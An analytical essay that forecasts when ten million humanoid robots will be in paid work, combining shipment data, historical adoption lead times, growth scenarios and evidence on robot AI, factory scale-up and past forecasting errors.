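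General Motors expected driverless taxis in big cities in 2019, and Brooks expected a service that could stop anywhere no earlier than 2032. San Francisco got one that was open to everyone in 2024, five years after General Motors' date and eight years before Brooks's. The companies' worst errors were about scale, which they got wrong by tens of thousands of cars or more. Brooks predicted the slow growth in numbers well but expected the first real service much too late. A forecaster should not assume that someone who correctly predicts when a new robot will first be useful will also correctly predict when it will be common, or the reverse.

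## A worked forecast for humanoid robots

Past lead times and current sales suggest a 40% chance that ten million humanoid robots will be in working use worldwide by the end of 2040. The chance rises to 70% by the end of 2050, and there is a 20% chance that the number never reaches ten million. These figures depend on several judgements, which forecasters can change in the steps below.

Ten million humanoids would be twice the number of industrial robots now in factories, and about one for every 45 manufacturing workers in the world. *Robots*, by Nayler and Vickery (2026), analysts at the investment firm Activant, puts the number of those workers at 450 million.

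In this forecast, a humanoid is a robot with a torso and two arms that moves on legs or wheels. It is in working use if it regularly does a job that the customer would otherwise pay a person or use another machine to do. This excludes robots in laboratories, classrooms and shows, and robots that only collect training data. Excluding shows is debatable, because owners can earn money by hiring out dancing robots for weddings, but demand for such robots is unlikely to reach millions.

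### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of how many humanoid robots were shipped or installed in 2025 differ by a third or more. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipped, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installed, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports over 18,000 shipped.

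For the first half of 2026 the highest count is more than double the lowest:

- 19,100 worldwide, from the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global, as reported by GDN Online
- more than 22,000 worldwide, from Counterpoint Research (2026)
- nearly 25,000 worldwide, from IDC, as reported by Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*
- more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026)
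- more than 40,000 from China alone, from a national industry group, as reported by Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as a shipment, but that can't explain why one count is twice another. Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only sales to outside customers, and leave out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers use themselves, according to Global Times (2026). Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, and these figures are within 10% of one another.

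The counts differ more for the smaller makers. Counterpoint credits the two leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, with about 16,700 robots in the half-year, and IDC credits them with about 13,600. That leaves roughly 5,300 for all other makers in Counterpoint's count and 11,400 in IDC's. Counterpoint and IDC may differ on which companies to include or which machines are humanoid. Unitree's own total, for example, leaves out robots with two arms on a wheeled base. For the industry group's figure to be right, small makers would have to account for even more robots, and Liao notes that the group did not disclose its method.

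Counterpoint has since added more than 16,000 robots for the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). This total is consistent with the 22,000 for the first half but does not independently confirm it, because both come from the same tracker. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, which looks cautious because reaching 50,000 would take only 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than in the third. The forecast in this section starts from 50,000, with 80,000 as a check in case the industry group is right.

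### Who buys them and how many do paid work

Most humanoid robots still go to entertainment, research and data collection, which together made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Service and guidance made up 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. IDC's breakdown is similar, with about 69% going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

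Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both. It put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The word "commercial" may explain the difference, because a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer.

Applying Counterpoint's shares to 50,000 robots gives about 18,500 in service, factory and warehouse jobs in 2026. Perhaps 3,000 more remain from 2025, making about 21,000 in total. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by Infox.ru says that factories and warehouses still use the robots mainly in pilot projects. Excluding those projects lowers the total to about 12,000. AgiBot says that more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). That is about 5% of the 20,000 it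 has built.

Humanoids that have jobs may also do them poorly. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

The fastest growth is now in places where efficiency matters less than in factories. According to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), parks, shops and other public places supplied most of the increase in the third quarter. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year. A robot that greets visitors can be slow or make mistakes without stopping a production line, so these sales are weak evidence that factories will also buy more robots.

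### Unitree, a fast hardware company

Unitree shows how quickly a robot maker can grow by selling to such customers. It began in August 2016, sold its first robot dog in 2017 and released its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023. The figures below come mainly from saranormous's English translation (2026) of the company's draft prospectus. The 2025 results come from China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The profit figures exclude one-off items.

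| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Company revenue (million yuan) | Adjusted profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 | 159 | −18 |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,000 | 393 | 78 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,000 | 1,700 | 591 |

Unitree also lost money in 2022, so its first profitable year in the published accounts was 2024, eight years after it was founded. It listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, a week before its tenth anniversary, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Uber also took ten years to list, and SpaceX took 24. Unitree's 1,000th humanoid came about two years after the first sale, the same as the median for earlier robots.

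Several things made this speed possible. Unitree already knew how to make motors, joints and control software from its robot dogs, and it sold more than 33,000 of those between 2023 and 2025. Its humanoids also became smaller and cheaper, so part of the fall in the average price reflects a change of product rather than lower costs. And universities that buy robots for research don't need them to work a full shift. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, wrote in October 2026 that Unitree's robots still serve mainly shows and research, and have not entered production work on a large scale.

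Unitree makes the same point in its prospectus. It warns investors that robot hands are not yet precise or durable enough, that the AI models meant to let robots handle unfamiliar tasks are still in testing, and that ordinary consumers have no pressing need for a humanoid. It expects "material delays" if these problems persist. Unitree is therefore good evidence that a hardware company can become profitable and go public in ten years, but much weaker evidence about when robots will do ordinary work, because it became profitable without solving that problem.

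Unitree's growth has already become more expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier, but its net profit fell by 17% as research spending rose by 250%.

### A forecast from past lead times

The historical method starts with the year of market introduction. For humanoids, 2023 is a reasonable choice, because Unitree sold its first five that year. In Gross and colleagues' study of 13 technologies, the median time from market introduction to 20% of peak use was 18 years, so humanoids would reach that level in 2041. Ten of the 13 took between 14 and 21 years, which would mean 2037 to 2044 for humanoids. The extremes are 2031, if humanoids spread as fast as the video recorder, and 2069, if they spread as slowly as the car.

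The starting year is debatable. SoftBank's Pepper, which had a head and two arms on a wheeled base, went on sale to the public in 2015, and counting from then would give 2033. But robots for research and shows may be equivalent to the demonstration power plants that Gross and colleagues left out. If so, the market for working humanoids is only now opening, and counting from 2027 would give 2045.

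These dates are optimistic because the 13 technologies were all successes. The median of 18 years applies only if humanoids succeed too, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of failure separately.

The milestone also differs from the target, because ten million robots are 20% of the peak only if the peak is 50 million, or roughly one humanoid for every nine manufacturing workers. For any other peak, a logistic curve can relate the date when the number in use reaches ten million to the date when it reaches 20% of the peak. On this curve, ln(Q / (L − Q)) rises by a constant k each year, where Q is the number in use and L is the peak.

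Suppose 20,000 humanoids are in working use at the end of 2026 and the peak is 500 million. The quantity is then −10.13. It has to reach −1.39, its value at 20% of the peak, by the end of 2041, so it must rise by 0.583 a year for 15 years. Ten million robots correspond to −3.89, a rise of 6.23. At 0.583 a year, that takes 10.7 years, so the number in use reaches ten million in 2037. The table repeats the calculation for other peaks.

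| Peak number in use | 20% of peak | Early growth needed | Year of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 4 million | 44% a year | 2045 |
| 50 million | 10 million | 54% a year | 2041 |
| 500 million | 100 million | 79% a year | 2037 |

A larger market brings the target forward, because use must grow faster to reach 20% of it by the same year. But a larger market might also take longer to fill, as the car market did, so the 2037 date is less certain than it looks. The middle row is the best single estimate from this method.

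### A forecast from growth

The other method uses current shipments and assumes a growth rate. If makers ship 50,000 robots in 2026 and shipments then grow by a fraction g each year, the total after n years, counting 2026 as the first, is

N = 50,000 × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

At 100% growth, g is 1 and the total after n years is 50,000 × (2^n − 1). After seven years, at the end of 2032, the total is 50,000 × 127, or 6.35 million. A year later it is 50,000 × 255, or 12.75 million, so it passes ten million in 2033. At 50% growth, the total passes ten million in 2037, when it rises from 8.55 million to 12.9 million. At 25% growth, it passes ten million in 2043, when it rises from 8.7 million to 10.9 million.

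These totals include every robot ever shipped, even those that have broken. If each robot lasts five years, the number in use at the end of a year is the sum of shipments in that year and the previous four. Some robots in use are in laboratories and shows. The last column of the table assumes that half of the robots in use are doing paid work by then, up from 37% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so having ten million at work requires 20 million in use.

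| Yearly growth in shipments | Ten million ever shipped | Ten million in use, five-year life | Ten million at work, five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2033 | 2033 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2037 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 25% | 2043 | 2045 | 2048 |
| 11% | 2056 | 2064 | 2070 |

The assumed five-year life hardly changes the fast cases, because when shipments double every year, 97% of all the robots ever made are less than five years old. When growth is slow, replacing worn-out robots takes up much of the output. Nobody yet knows whether five years is right, and Unitree says the durability of general-purpose robots has not been verified at scale.

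The disputed 2026 count affects the forecast less than the growth rate does. Starting from 80,000 robots instead of 50,000 moves the dates in the second column for the three faster rates only one or two years earlier, to 2032, 2036 and 2041. Changing the growth rate can move the dates by decades.

Counterpoint expects shipments to grow by 210% in 2026, but no maker can keep that up for long. Factory robots grew by 36% a year in their fastest decade and by about 11% a year afterwards, which is why the table includes that rate. Doubling every year until 2033 would mean shipping 6.4 million humanoids that year, more than ten times the number of industrial robots now installed each year.

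Steady growth of 50% a year can approximate a more realistic path in which growth starts fast and then slows. If shipments double each year until 2030 and then grow by 30% a year, ten million robots will be at work in 2038, a year earlier than on the steady path.

### Combining the two methods

Each method can give probabilities that assume humanoids eventually succeed. For the lead-time method, a forecaster can add each of the 13 historical lead times to 2023 and count how many of the dates fall by a given year. One falls by 2035 and five by 2040. If the peak is 50 million, these are also the dates when humanoids would reach the target. The percentages in the table are rounded to the nearest 10%, partly because the LED bulb's lead time has not ended yet.

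Reasonable weights for the growth method are 20% on annual growth of 100%, 40% on 50% growth, 25% on 25% growth and 15% on 11% growth. The 50% rate gets the most weight because it allows for a few more years of very rapid growth followed by a slowdown. The two slower rates together get as much, because early buyers such as universities and amusement parks can't absorb millions of robots, and factories may not take over as the main buyers in time.

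This forecast weights the two methods equally. The lead-time method is based on real histories, but the only fact about humanoids it uses is their starting date. The growth method uses current humanoid sales but requires an assumption about future growth.

The remaining possibility is that ten million humanoids never work at the same time. Of the seven earlier robots compared above, only iRobot's cleaners have passed ten million sales, and factory arms have reached five million after more than 60 years. The seven are too few and too different to give a reliable base rate, but they show that a robot can have lasting success without reaching ten million.

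The human shape may also be the wrong one. Nayler and Vickery point out that restaurants wash dishes with dishwashing machines, not humanoids. They also cite a farm machine that kills 100,000 weeds an hour with lasers, a rate that a robot bending over each weed could not match. The case for humanoids is that they fit into buildings designed for people and could switch between tasks, so a buyer wouldn't need a separate machine for each. The target is also easier to reach because it includes robots on wheels. A 20% chance of never reaching it is a judgement that gives both arguments some weight.

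| By the end of | Lead times, if humanoids succeed | Growth, if humanoids succeed | Average | With a 20% chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| 2040 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 2045 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| 2050 | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 70% |

The remaining 30% is the 20% chance of never plus a 10% chance of a date after 2050. Linear interpolation between the rows gives a median of early 2044. The median would be 2040 if humanoids were certain to succeed.

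The median changes little with the weighting of the methods. Using lead times alone gives 2043, and giving three-quarters of the weight to growth gives 2044. The chance of failure matters more. Lowering it to 10% moves the median to 2042, and raising it to 40% moves it to 2049. For anyone who disagrees with this forecast, whether humanoids will beat other machines is therefore a better first question than how fast they will spread.

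### Comparison with published forecasts

Banks and research firms forecast yearly shipments or revenue, so their figures have to be converted into robots in use. The table assumes 50,000 shipments in 2026, except for Smart Analytics Global, where it uses the firm's own estimate of 60,000. It then extends each forecaster's implied growth rate until ten million robots are in use, assuming each robot lasts five years and counting robots whether or not they do paid work. Omdia's figure comes from Gizmochina (2026), and Morgan Stanley's comes from *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026).

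| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied growth | Ten million in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Over 750,000 shipped in 2030 | 97% a year | 2033 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 shipped in 2030 | 70% a year | 2035 |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 446,000 shipped in 2030 | 73% a year | 2035 |
| Omdia | Nearly 2.6 million shipped in 2035 | 55% a year | 2036 |
| Goldman Sachs | $38 billion market in 2035 | 43% a year | 2038 |

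Goldman Sachs forecast revenue in early 2024, so converting its forecast to a number of robots requires a price. The table uses $30,000, about the average that IDC found for the first half of 2026, which gives 1.27 million robots in 2035. At $15,000 each, the same revenue would mean 2.5 million robots, close to Omdia's figure.

All five dates are earlier than the median of 2044 in the forecast above, which gives a 12% chance by 2035 and about 29% by 2038. Much of the difference comes from what is counted, because the published totals include robots in laboratories. The published forecasts also describe what happens if the industry succeeds. Extending their growth rates past their final year assumes that growth never slows, which none of the forecasters has claimed.

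Recent revisions support earlier dates. In January, Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 to 28,000. In June, it raised that forecast to 50,000 and its 2030 forecast from 262,000 to 446,000. The growth rate between 2026 and 2030 barely changed, from about 75% a year to 73%, so the bank in effect made the same curve start about a year earlier. IDC also raised its 2030 forecast, from 510,000 in April to over 750,000 by the end of September. Analysts have therefore been too cautious about early shipments, but no one can yet check their forecasts for later years.

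Individual companies, by contrast, have been too optimistic. Nayler and Vickery report that Tesla aimed to make about 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and shipped around 150. Figure, an American start-up, was valued at $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots. Nayler and Vickery calculate that to justify that price at a stock-market listing in 2028 or 2029, Figure would need to be renting out about 215,000 robots at $1,000 a month. That is roughly ten times the number of humanoids now at work from all makers combined.

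### What should change the forecast

A forecaster can revise these probabilities every year, and some of the most useful evidence will arrive in 2027:

- **Shipments.** The 100% path requires 100,000 robots in 2027, the 50% path 75,000 and the 25% path 62,500. The same tracker should supply both years' figures, since switching from Counterpoint's count to the industry group's would create growth that never happened.
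- **The share doing paid work.** Counterpoint has forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and warehouses took 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. A share above 50% would be strong evidence for earlier dates, even if it fell short of the forecast.
- **Repeat orders.** A factory that tries ten robots and then buys 200 has found them useful. A series of new trials at different factories shows only curiosity. Counterpoint expects wider factory use in the first half of 2027, so a lack of large repeat orders by the end of that year would count against the faster paths.
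- **Output compared with a person's.** A $30,000 robot that lasts five years costs $6,000 a year before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it does half as much as a worker in one shift, it pays only where that worker costs more than $12,000 a year. Working two shifts, or matching a person's speed, would halve the threshold.
- **Money and trade.** Investment in Chinese humanoid makers fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, and China will require export licences for large legged robots from 29 December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A long drought would slow growth and close some makers, though the strongest could survive it.
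- **Competing machines.** If warehouses and factories that tested humanoids choose fixed arms or simpler wheeled robots instead, the chance of never reaching ten million should rise.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to revise the weights. The rule multiplies the weight on each path by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that path is correct. Suppose shipments reach 100,000 in 2027. A forecaster might judge the chance of this at 90% on the 100% path, 40% on the 50% path, 15% on the 25% path and 5% on the 11% path. Growth varies from year to year, so no path makes this result certain or impossible.

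Multiplying by the original weights gives 0.18, 0.16, 0.0375 and 0.0075, which add up to 0.385. Dividing each by that sum gives new weights of 47%, 42%, 10% and 2%. With the rest of the forecast unchanged, the chance of ten million working humanoids by the end of 2035 rises from 12% to 23%, and the chance by the end of 2040 from 40% to 51%. One good year would bring the median forward by about four years, from 2044 to 2040. If most of those 100,000 robots went to laboratories and shows, the revision should be smaller.

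## When to expect faster adoption than the past suggests

Half the weight in the humanoid forecast comes from the lead times of 13 technologies, all but one of which went on sale before 1995. Their makers had neither AI to control the product nor a Chinese electronics industry of today's size to supply the parts. People who expect robots to spread faster argue that AI is supplying the missing software, that manufacturers can convert factories quickly, that China already makes most of the parts, and that robots will eventually build more robots. Each argument applies to only some causes of delay, so none justifies shortening the whole lead time.

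### Better robot software

A person steering a robot by remote control can often get it to do chores that it can't do alone. The robot's motors and hands are good enough for those chores, but its software isn't. If AI provides the missing software, existing robots will become more useful without a redesign.

The best-known factory result comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind introduced as its most capable robot-control model (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of a bin in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. It succeeded 96% of the time (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

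DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely we can estimate the success rate. If 48 out of 50 attempts succeeded, the true rate could be from about 86% to 99.5%. With 480 out of 500, the range would be about 94% to 97.5%. The pace matters too, because a robot that takes three times as long as a worker may not be worth having even if it makes no mistakes.

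Sorting brackets is also one of the model's better tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and took a hanging cup down to a table in 75%. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, though the previous model had never succeeded at this.

General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher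 rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

Neither result shows how long a physical robot can work before it needs repair, how safely it can work near people, or whether a factory would buy it. Simulated robots don't wear out or damage a customer's property. The failures with dishes and laundry are still informative, because household robots would have to do those jobs.

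The speed at which robots' test scores improve is stronger evidence for earlier adoption than the scores themselves. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on tests by the robotics company XDOF, which had real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded.

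Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar jump across many tests. Playground, which evaluates robot software, says that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. The index measures the odds of beating an older model called π0, which makes the improvement sound larger than it is. The best system's odds are now 104 to 1. If they were a ninth of that three months earlier, its share of wins rose from about 92% to 99%. A more useful measure is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, which rose from 25% to 43% in three months on five long-running benchmarks. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

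Better software can also remove the need for a part. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed challenges for humanoid robots and expected some of them, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, to require sensors that measure force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. The company Physical Intelligence had succeeded without force sensors by training its model on more demonstrations.

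According to the same interview, each new task has been expensive because a person steers the robot through it hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. A language model that needs five practice attempts would make it far cheaper to find out whether a robot can do a particular job. So AI is weakening two of the six causes of delay, slow redesigns and expensive experiments, at least when the change is to software.

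It does less for mechanical design. AlixPartners' estimated saving of eight months would shorten a five-year car programme by 13%. New robot bodies also still need their own software. In tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when driving a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when supervising a controller that engineers had already trained. *Robot-Use Agents* notes long pauses between commands, caused by the models' slow thinking and internet delays, and warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Its author expects engineers to overcome these problems, which at present matter most in dangerous work.

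### Converting car factories

Even with perfect software, companies would have to build millions of robots. The usual precedent for scaling up manufacturing quickly is the American car industry in the Second World War. It stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and went on to produce about a fifth of the country's war equipment by value.

General Motors turned five car and parts plants on the East Coast into an aircraft division. The first Wildcat fighter from the plant in Linden, New Jersey, flew by about the end of August 1942, roughly half a year after the plant stopped making cars. By 1945 the division had built more than 13,000 naval aircraft.

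Other famous wartime factories were built new rather than converted. Chrysler began work on a tank factory near Detroit in September 1940, finished its first tank the following April and built about 22,000 during the war. Ford broke ground at Willow Run in April 1941 and completed its first B-24 bomber there in September 1942. For months afterwards the plant produced so few aircraft that people nicknamed it "Willit Run". By 1944 it was finishing about one bomber an hour, and it made almost 8,700 in total, including kits for other factories to assemble.

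These companies had advantages that a robot maker lacks. The government was a guaranteed buyer, paid for much of the equipment and banned the production of competing civilian goods. Grumman, which designed the Wildcat, gave General Motors finished designs, parts and aircraft held together with removable screws so that car workers could take them apart and study them. The half-year at Linden is therefore the time needed to convert a factory for a product that already worked, with nearly unlimited money and a guaranteed buyer.

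Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, measured how much such emergencies raise production growth. American fighter output grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime demand and 2.8-fold a year after it. Tank output grew 2.57-fold a year before and 4.47-fold after. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high after the demand as before it. Synthetic rubber grew faster, but from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build.

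Peacetime conversions can be nearly as quick. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant needs six to ten months to retool for a different product, compared with two years or more for a new Western factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if money is no obstacle.

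Factory space need not be the main obstacle, provided that robot makers learn to use it as efficiently as carmakers do. On the assumptions in the humanoid forecast, ten million robots at work means 20 million in use, and replacing them every five years takes four million robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, so this output would need about 44 million square feet, or 15 plants the size of Ford's Louisville factory, one of their examples of a conversion. But the assumed density is 60% of a target set by the American robot maker Agility, whose factory currently produces at most a twelfth as many robots per square foot.

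### China's suppliers

Converted factories also need parts, and humanoids have an advantage over many earlier machines because phones, cars and drones already use similar batteries, cameras and sensors. The world makes about seven billion cameras and two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, according to Denain and Rivière, far more than robots will need for many years. China makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries.

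For more specialised parts, Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world's present output could support if all of it went to them:

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids is about ten times this year's shipments. If shipments doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, they would pass that ceiling in 2030. The real limit is lower, because other machines need reducers too, and complex hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

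Suppliers can expand, however, because reducers need far less precision than chips and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. They add that Chinese suppliers accept low profits and are close to the companies that assemble and use the robots, so they can revise a part sooner than their more scattered Japanese competitors. Chinese makers of robot dogs already sell basic models for about $1,600, undercutting the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90%.

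Established suppliers shorten the delays caused by building factories and by high early prices, but how much a robot maker benefits depends on where it is based. China produces about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which many robot motors contain. When it restricted exports of them in April 2025, Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. A forecaster should use Chinese lead times for a Chinese company, but not assume that an American one can match them.

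### Robots that build robots

The most dramatic argument for acceleration is that capable robots could make more robots, which would then make still more. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought divide the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and raises their productivity. Physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
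2. Robots replace the human workers. Factories and robots could together build a full copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Extremely small machines build things from the molecular scale upwards. They could eventually double in days or weeks.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage. Using data on American industry, he concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth* explains the method, which uses tables of what each industry buys from the others (input-output tables) to work out how fast the economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings if labour were free. Suppose that equipment worth $100 billion could make another $100 billion of equipment in a year, after replacing whatever wore out. If owners reinvested everything, the stock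 would double annually.

Doubling every year is no faster than the fastest path in the humanoid forecast, and slower than the growth in shipments that Counterpoint expects for 2026. But robots that build robots could make such growth last longer, because worker shortages normally slow an industry as it grows. Without that limit, doubling every year could turn ten million robots into a billion in under seven years.

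The argument requires robots to do nearly all the work, including mining, transport and building factories. If robots do 90% of the work of making robots and the number of human workers stays the same, output can rise at most tenfold, because people still have to do the remaining 10%. If robots do half the work, output can only double. The robots that managed five dishes in 90 attempts are far from this stage. Denain and Rivière also expect the effect to begin only after companies have put many capable robots to work, and they leave it out of their estimates for 2030.

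The first stage could begin sooner because it needs no advanced robots, but no whole economy has grown tenfold in a few years. American fighter production grew during the war at a rate that would multiply output tenfold in a little over two years. Total American manufacturing only about doubled between 1940 and 1943, because much of the labour and material for weapons came from other industries.

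Davidson, Hadshar and Binder estimate how quickly automated industry could grow once it exists. They don't establish when robots will become capable enough to start it, which is the harder question for a forecast that ends in 2040 or 2050.

### Reasons for adoption to stay slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against rapid change. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Companies and legal systems change slowly, they argue, so methods can improve every few months while everyday work stays much the same. They expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous.

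Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came roughly 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings and jobs to suit.

Humanoids could avoid part of this delay. Their makers chose the human shape so that customers would not have to rebuild their workplaces, much as new locomotives could use existing railway tracks. A single large employer can also adopt robots faster than an economy of small firms. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 and had a million warehouse robots by 2025. But Amazon designed its warehouses around those robots, and a small manufacturer may not have anyone who can supervise or repair a humanoid. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weakest for big warehouses and strongest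 for hospitals, care homes and small businesses.

AI has shortened safety approval less than any other delay. Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary machine safe, but a two-legged humanoid may fall on a bystander when it loses power. Software that learns is also hard to approve, because each update can change how the robot moves. A maker still needs about three million attempts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. Simulation can find many errors before those attempts, but it doesn't reduce the number needed.

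Demand is another limit. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. IDC forecasts shipments of a little over 750,000 in 2030. Manufacturers could probably build more robots than analysts expect them to sell, so usefulness and price look like tighter limits than factory capacity.

A shortage of raw materials is unlikely to stop companies from building ten million humanoids. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 600,000 tonnes, less than half a percent of the weight of the vehicles that carmakers produce every year. Binder argues that scarcity isn't a hard barrier even to much faster industrial growth, and he may be right in the long run. But a new mine has typically taken more than 16 years to go from discovery to production, so building billions of robots could cause shortages that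 building ten million would not.

### How cautious forecasts have fared

Forecasts of slow adoption have a poor record in some fields. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, or about 12% a year. Capacity grew by about 40% a year and passed 244 gigawatts in 2016. The agency raised its figures in later reports, but for years it kept projecting that annual installations would level off soon after each report.

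Anyone who used these IEA scenarios as forecasts should have learned to adjust them upward, because they were repeatedly too low. In fairness to the IEA, the scenarios showed the effect of existing policies and were not predictions, and governments then added subsidies that the scenarios had left out.

Forecasts of solar costs were no better. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that reduced costs by 80%, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

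Forecasters have made the same mistake about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

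These results concern software over a short period. A developer can release a better model to every customer on the same day, and an AI system can solve Olympiad problems without anyone approving a machine or filling a factory with equipment. The tournament is a reason to expect robot software to improve sooner than most people predict too, as happened with Holson's challenges, but it is little help in predicting how many robots will be at work in 2035.

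Solar power is a better precedent for hardware, but relying on it alone would again mean counting only the successes. In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear power worldwide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 350. The car executives who promised driverless taxis by 2021 were also much too optimistic. A general rule that official forecasts of new machines are too low would have been wrong in both cases.

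Solar panels and reactors differ in ways a forecaster could have seen at the time. Panels are small and identical, factories can make millions of them, and their price fell as output grew. Reactors are huge, need separate approval for each site, and became more expensive in several countries as builders gained experience. Humanoids resemble panels in size and manufacture but are closer to reactors in their need for safety approval. Unlike either, they can't yet do most of the work buyers would want from them.

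The solar record therefore supports higher adoption forecasts for robots that already do a job well and keep getting cheaper, such as warehouse vehicles. For general-purpose humanoids, it supports forecasting faster adoption once they become useful, but not that they will become useful sooner.

### Shortening only the stages that have changed

A sensible rule is to divide a lead time into stages and shorten a stage only if the cause of its length has changed. The forecaster should have a measurement for each change, such as a recent factory's construction time. Evidence that technology in general is moving faster is not enough to shorten a stage.

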